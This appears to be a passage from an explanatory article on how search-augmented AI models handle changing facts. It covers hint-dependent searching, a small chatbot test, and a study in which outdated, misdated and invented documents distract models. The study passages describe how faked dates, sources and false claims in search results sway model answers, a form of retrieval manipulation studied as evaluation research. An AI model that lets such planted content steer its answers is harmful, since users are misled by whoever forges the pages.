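More than half of the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions for which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share for which it should have searched but didn't. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on questions with a hint, and 0.57 or 0.58 on those without one. The models were evidently responding to the wording as well as to gaps in their knowledge. The researchers ran each question only once, and because of a programming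 mistake, GPT-5 mini never received an instruction to limit its searches.

Facts that have changed are probably harder still. A model has no stored answer to a question about one day's metal prices, and that gap may prompt it to search. But if someone asks who the mayor of a town is, the model may recall the old mayor's name with high confidence, and nothing in the question suggests that the answer is out of date.

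Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in September 2026 with five questions about recent events and products. ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini four and Claude two, although Claude had search switched on. Claude named the iPhone 17 series as the newest, but Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro.

Another of the chatbot's mistakes can't have come from its training data alone. Asked for the newest flagship Claude model, it said Opus 5 was the newest one open to the public, then mentioned Fable 5.1 in the same answer. The article identifies the chatbot as Claude 4.6, whose training data ended months before Fable 5.1 existed. Claude must have found the name in a search or in the instructions in its prompt, and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Five questions are far too few to rank the products.

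### Choosing between the results

Models often answer incorrectly even after finding the right page. In October 2026, Hu, Singh and colleagues tested 13 models on 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks (*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*). Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6 to 70.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0 to 64.6 per cent, but the much smaller Qwen3 8B's only from 11.8 to 16.0 per cent.

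They then traced the mistakes of the two best models. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the search had found the necessary information and whether the model could answer correctly from only the correct documents. If it could, they put the other search results back. The most common problem was distraction, in which the model went wrong only when it also saw those other results.

Hu and colleagues built fixed sets of documents of roughly equal length to find out which pages caused the damage. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 mini.

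| Documents in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct documents only | 70.8 per cent |
| Correct and outdated documents | 64.6 per cent |
| Outdated documents and others that answer a slightly different question | 55.6 per cent |
| The same mix, plus old news with a new date and invented claims | 43.1 per cent |
| The last set, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0 per cent |

All the sets include the correct documents. Outdated pages did fairly little harm, because a model can often get the right answer by trusting the newest page. That strategy fails when the newer page answers a different question. In one example, older pages listed two people as tied for the most Album of the Year wins, with four each. A page from 2026 listed Taylor Swift as having the most wins, but only among artists.

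The models also relied heavily on a page's date and source. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the sources of correct and unreliable pages lowered it by 23.6 points. It makes some sense to judge pages by date and publisher, as people do, but relying on them lets anyone who can fake a date or an address influence the answer.

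Asking a model to assess each document before answering sometimes helped. On the set with false claims and visible addresses, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 per cent but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8 to 19.8 per cent.

GPT-5.4 mini still got 29 per cent of the questions wrong when it was given only the correct documents. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to misinterpretation, for example of a table. A wrong answer would look the same if the model had answered from memory instead of using the documents, so the result doesn't show how often models do that.

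Outdated knowledge can also lead a model to search for the wrong thing. If a model treats 2025 as the current year when it is already 2026, it may add "2025" to its search and get last year's pages. OpenAI listed easier framing of searches as one benefit of GPT-4o's newer training data. Models with search therefore still need their weights updated from time to time.

Models can usually reason with the right fact once it is in the prompt, though less reliably than they can repeat it, as the experiment with 100 news events showed. A harder problem is that a search brings a fact into only one conversation, and only if something in that conversation prompts the model to search. For example, if a country changes its visa rules, a model will probably search when someone asks about visas, but it may rely on the old rules when someone asks for a three-week route through five countries.
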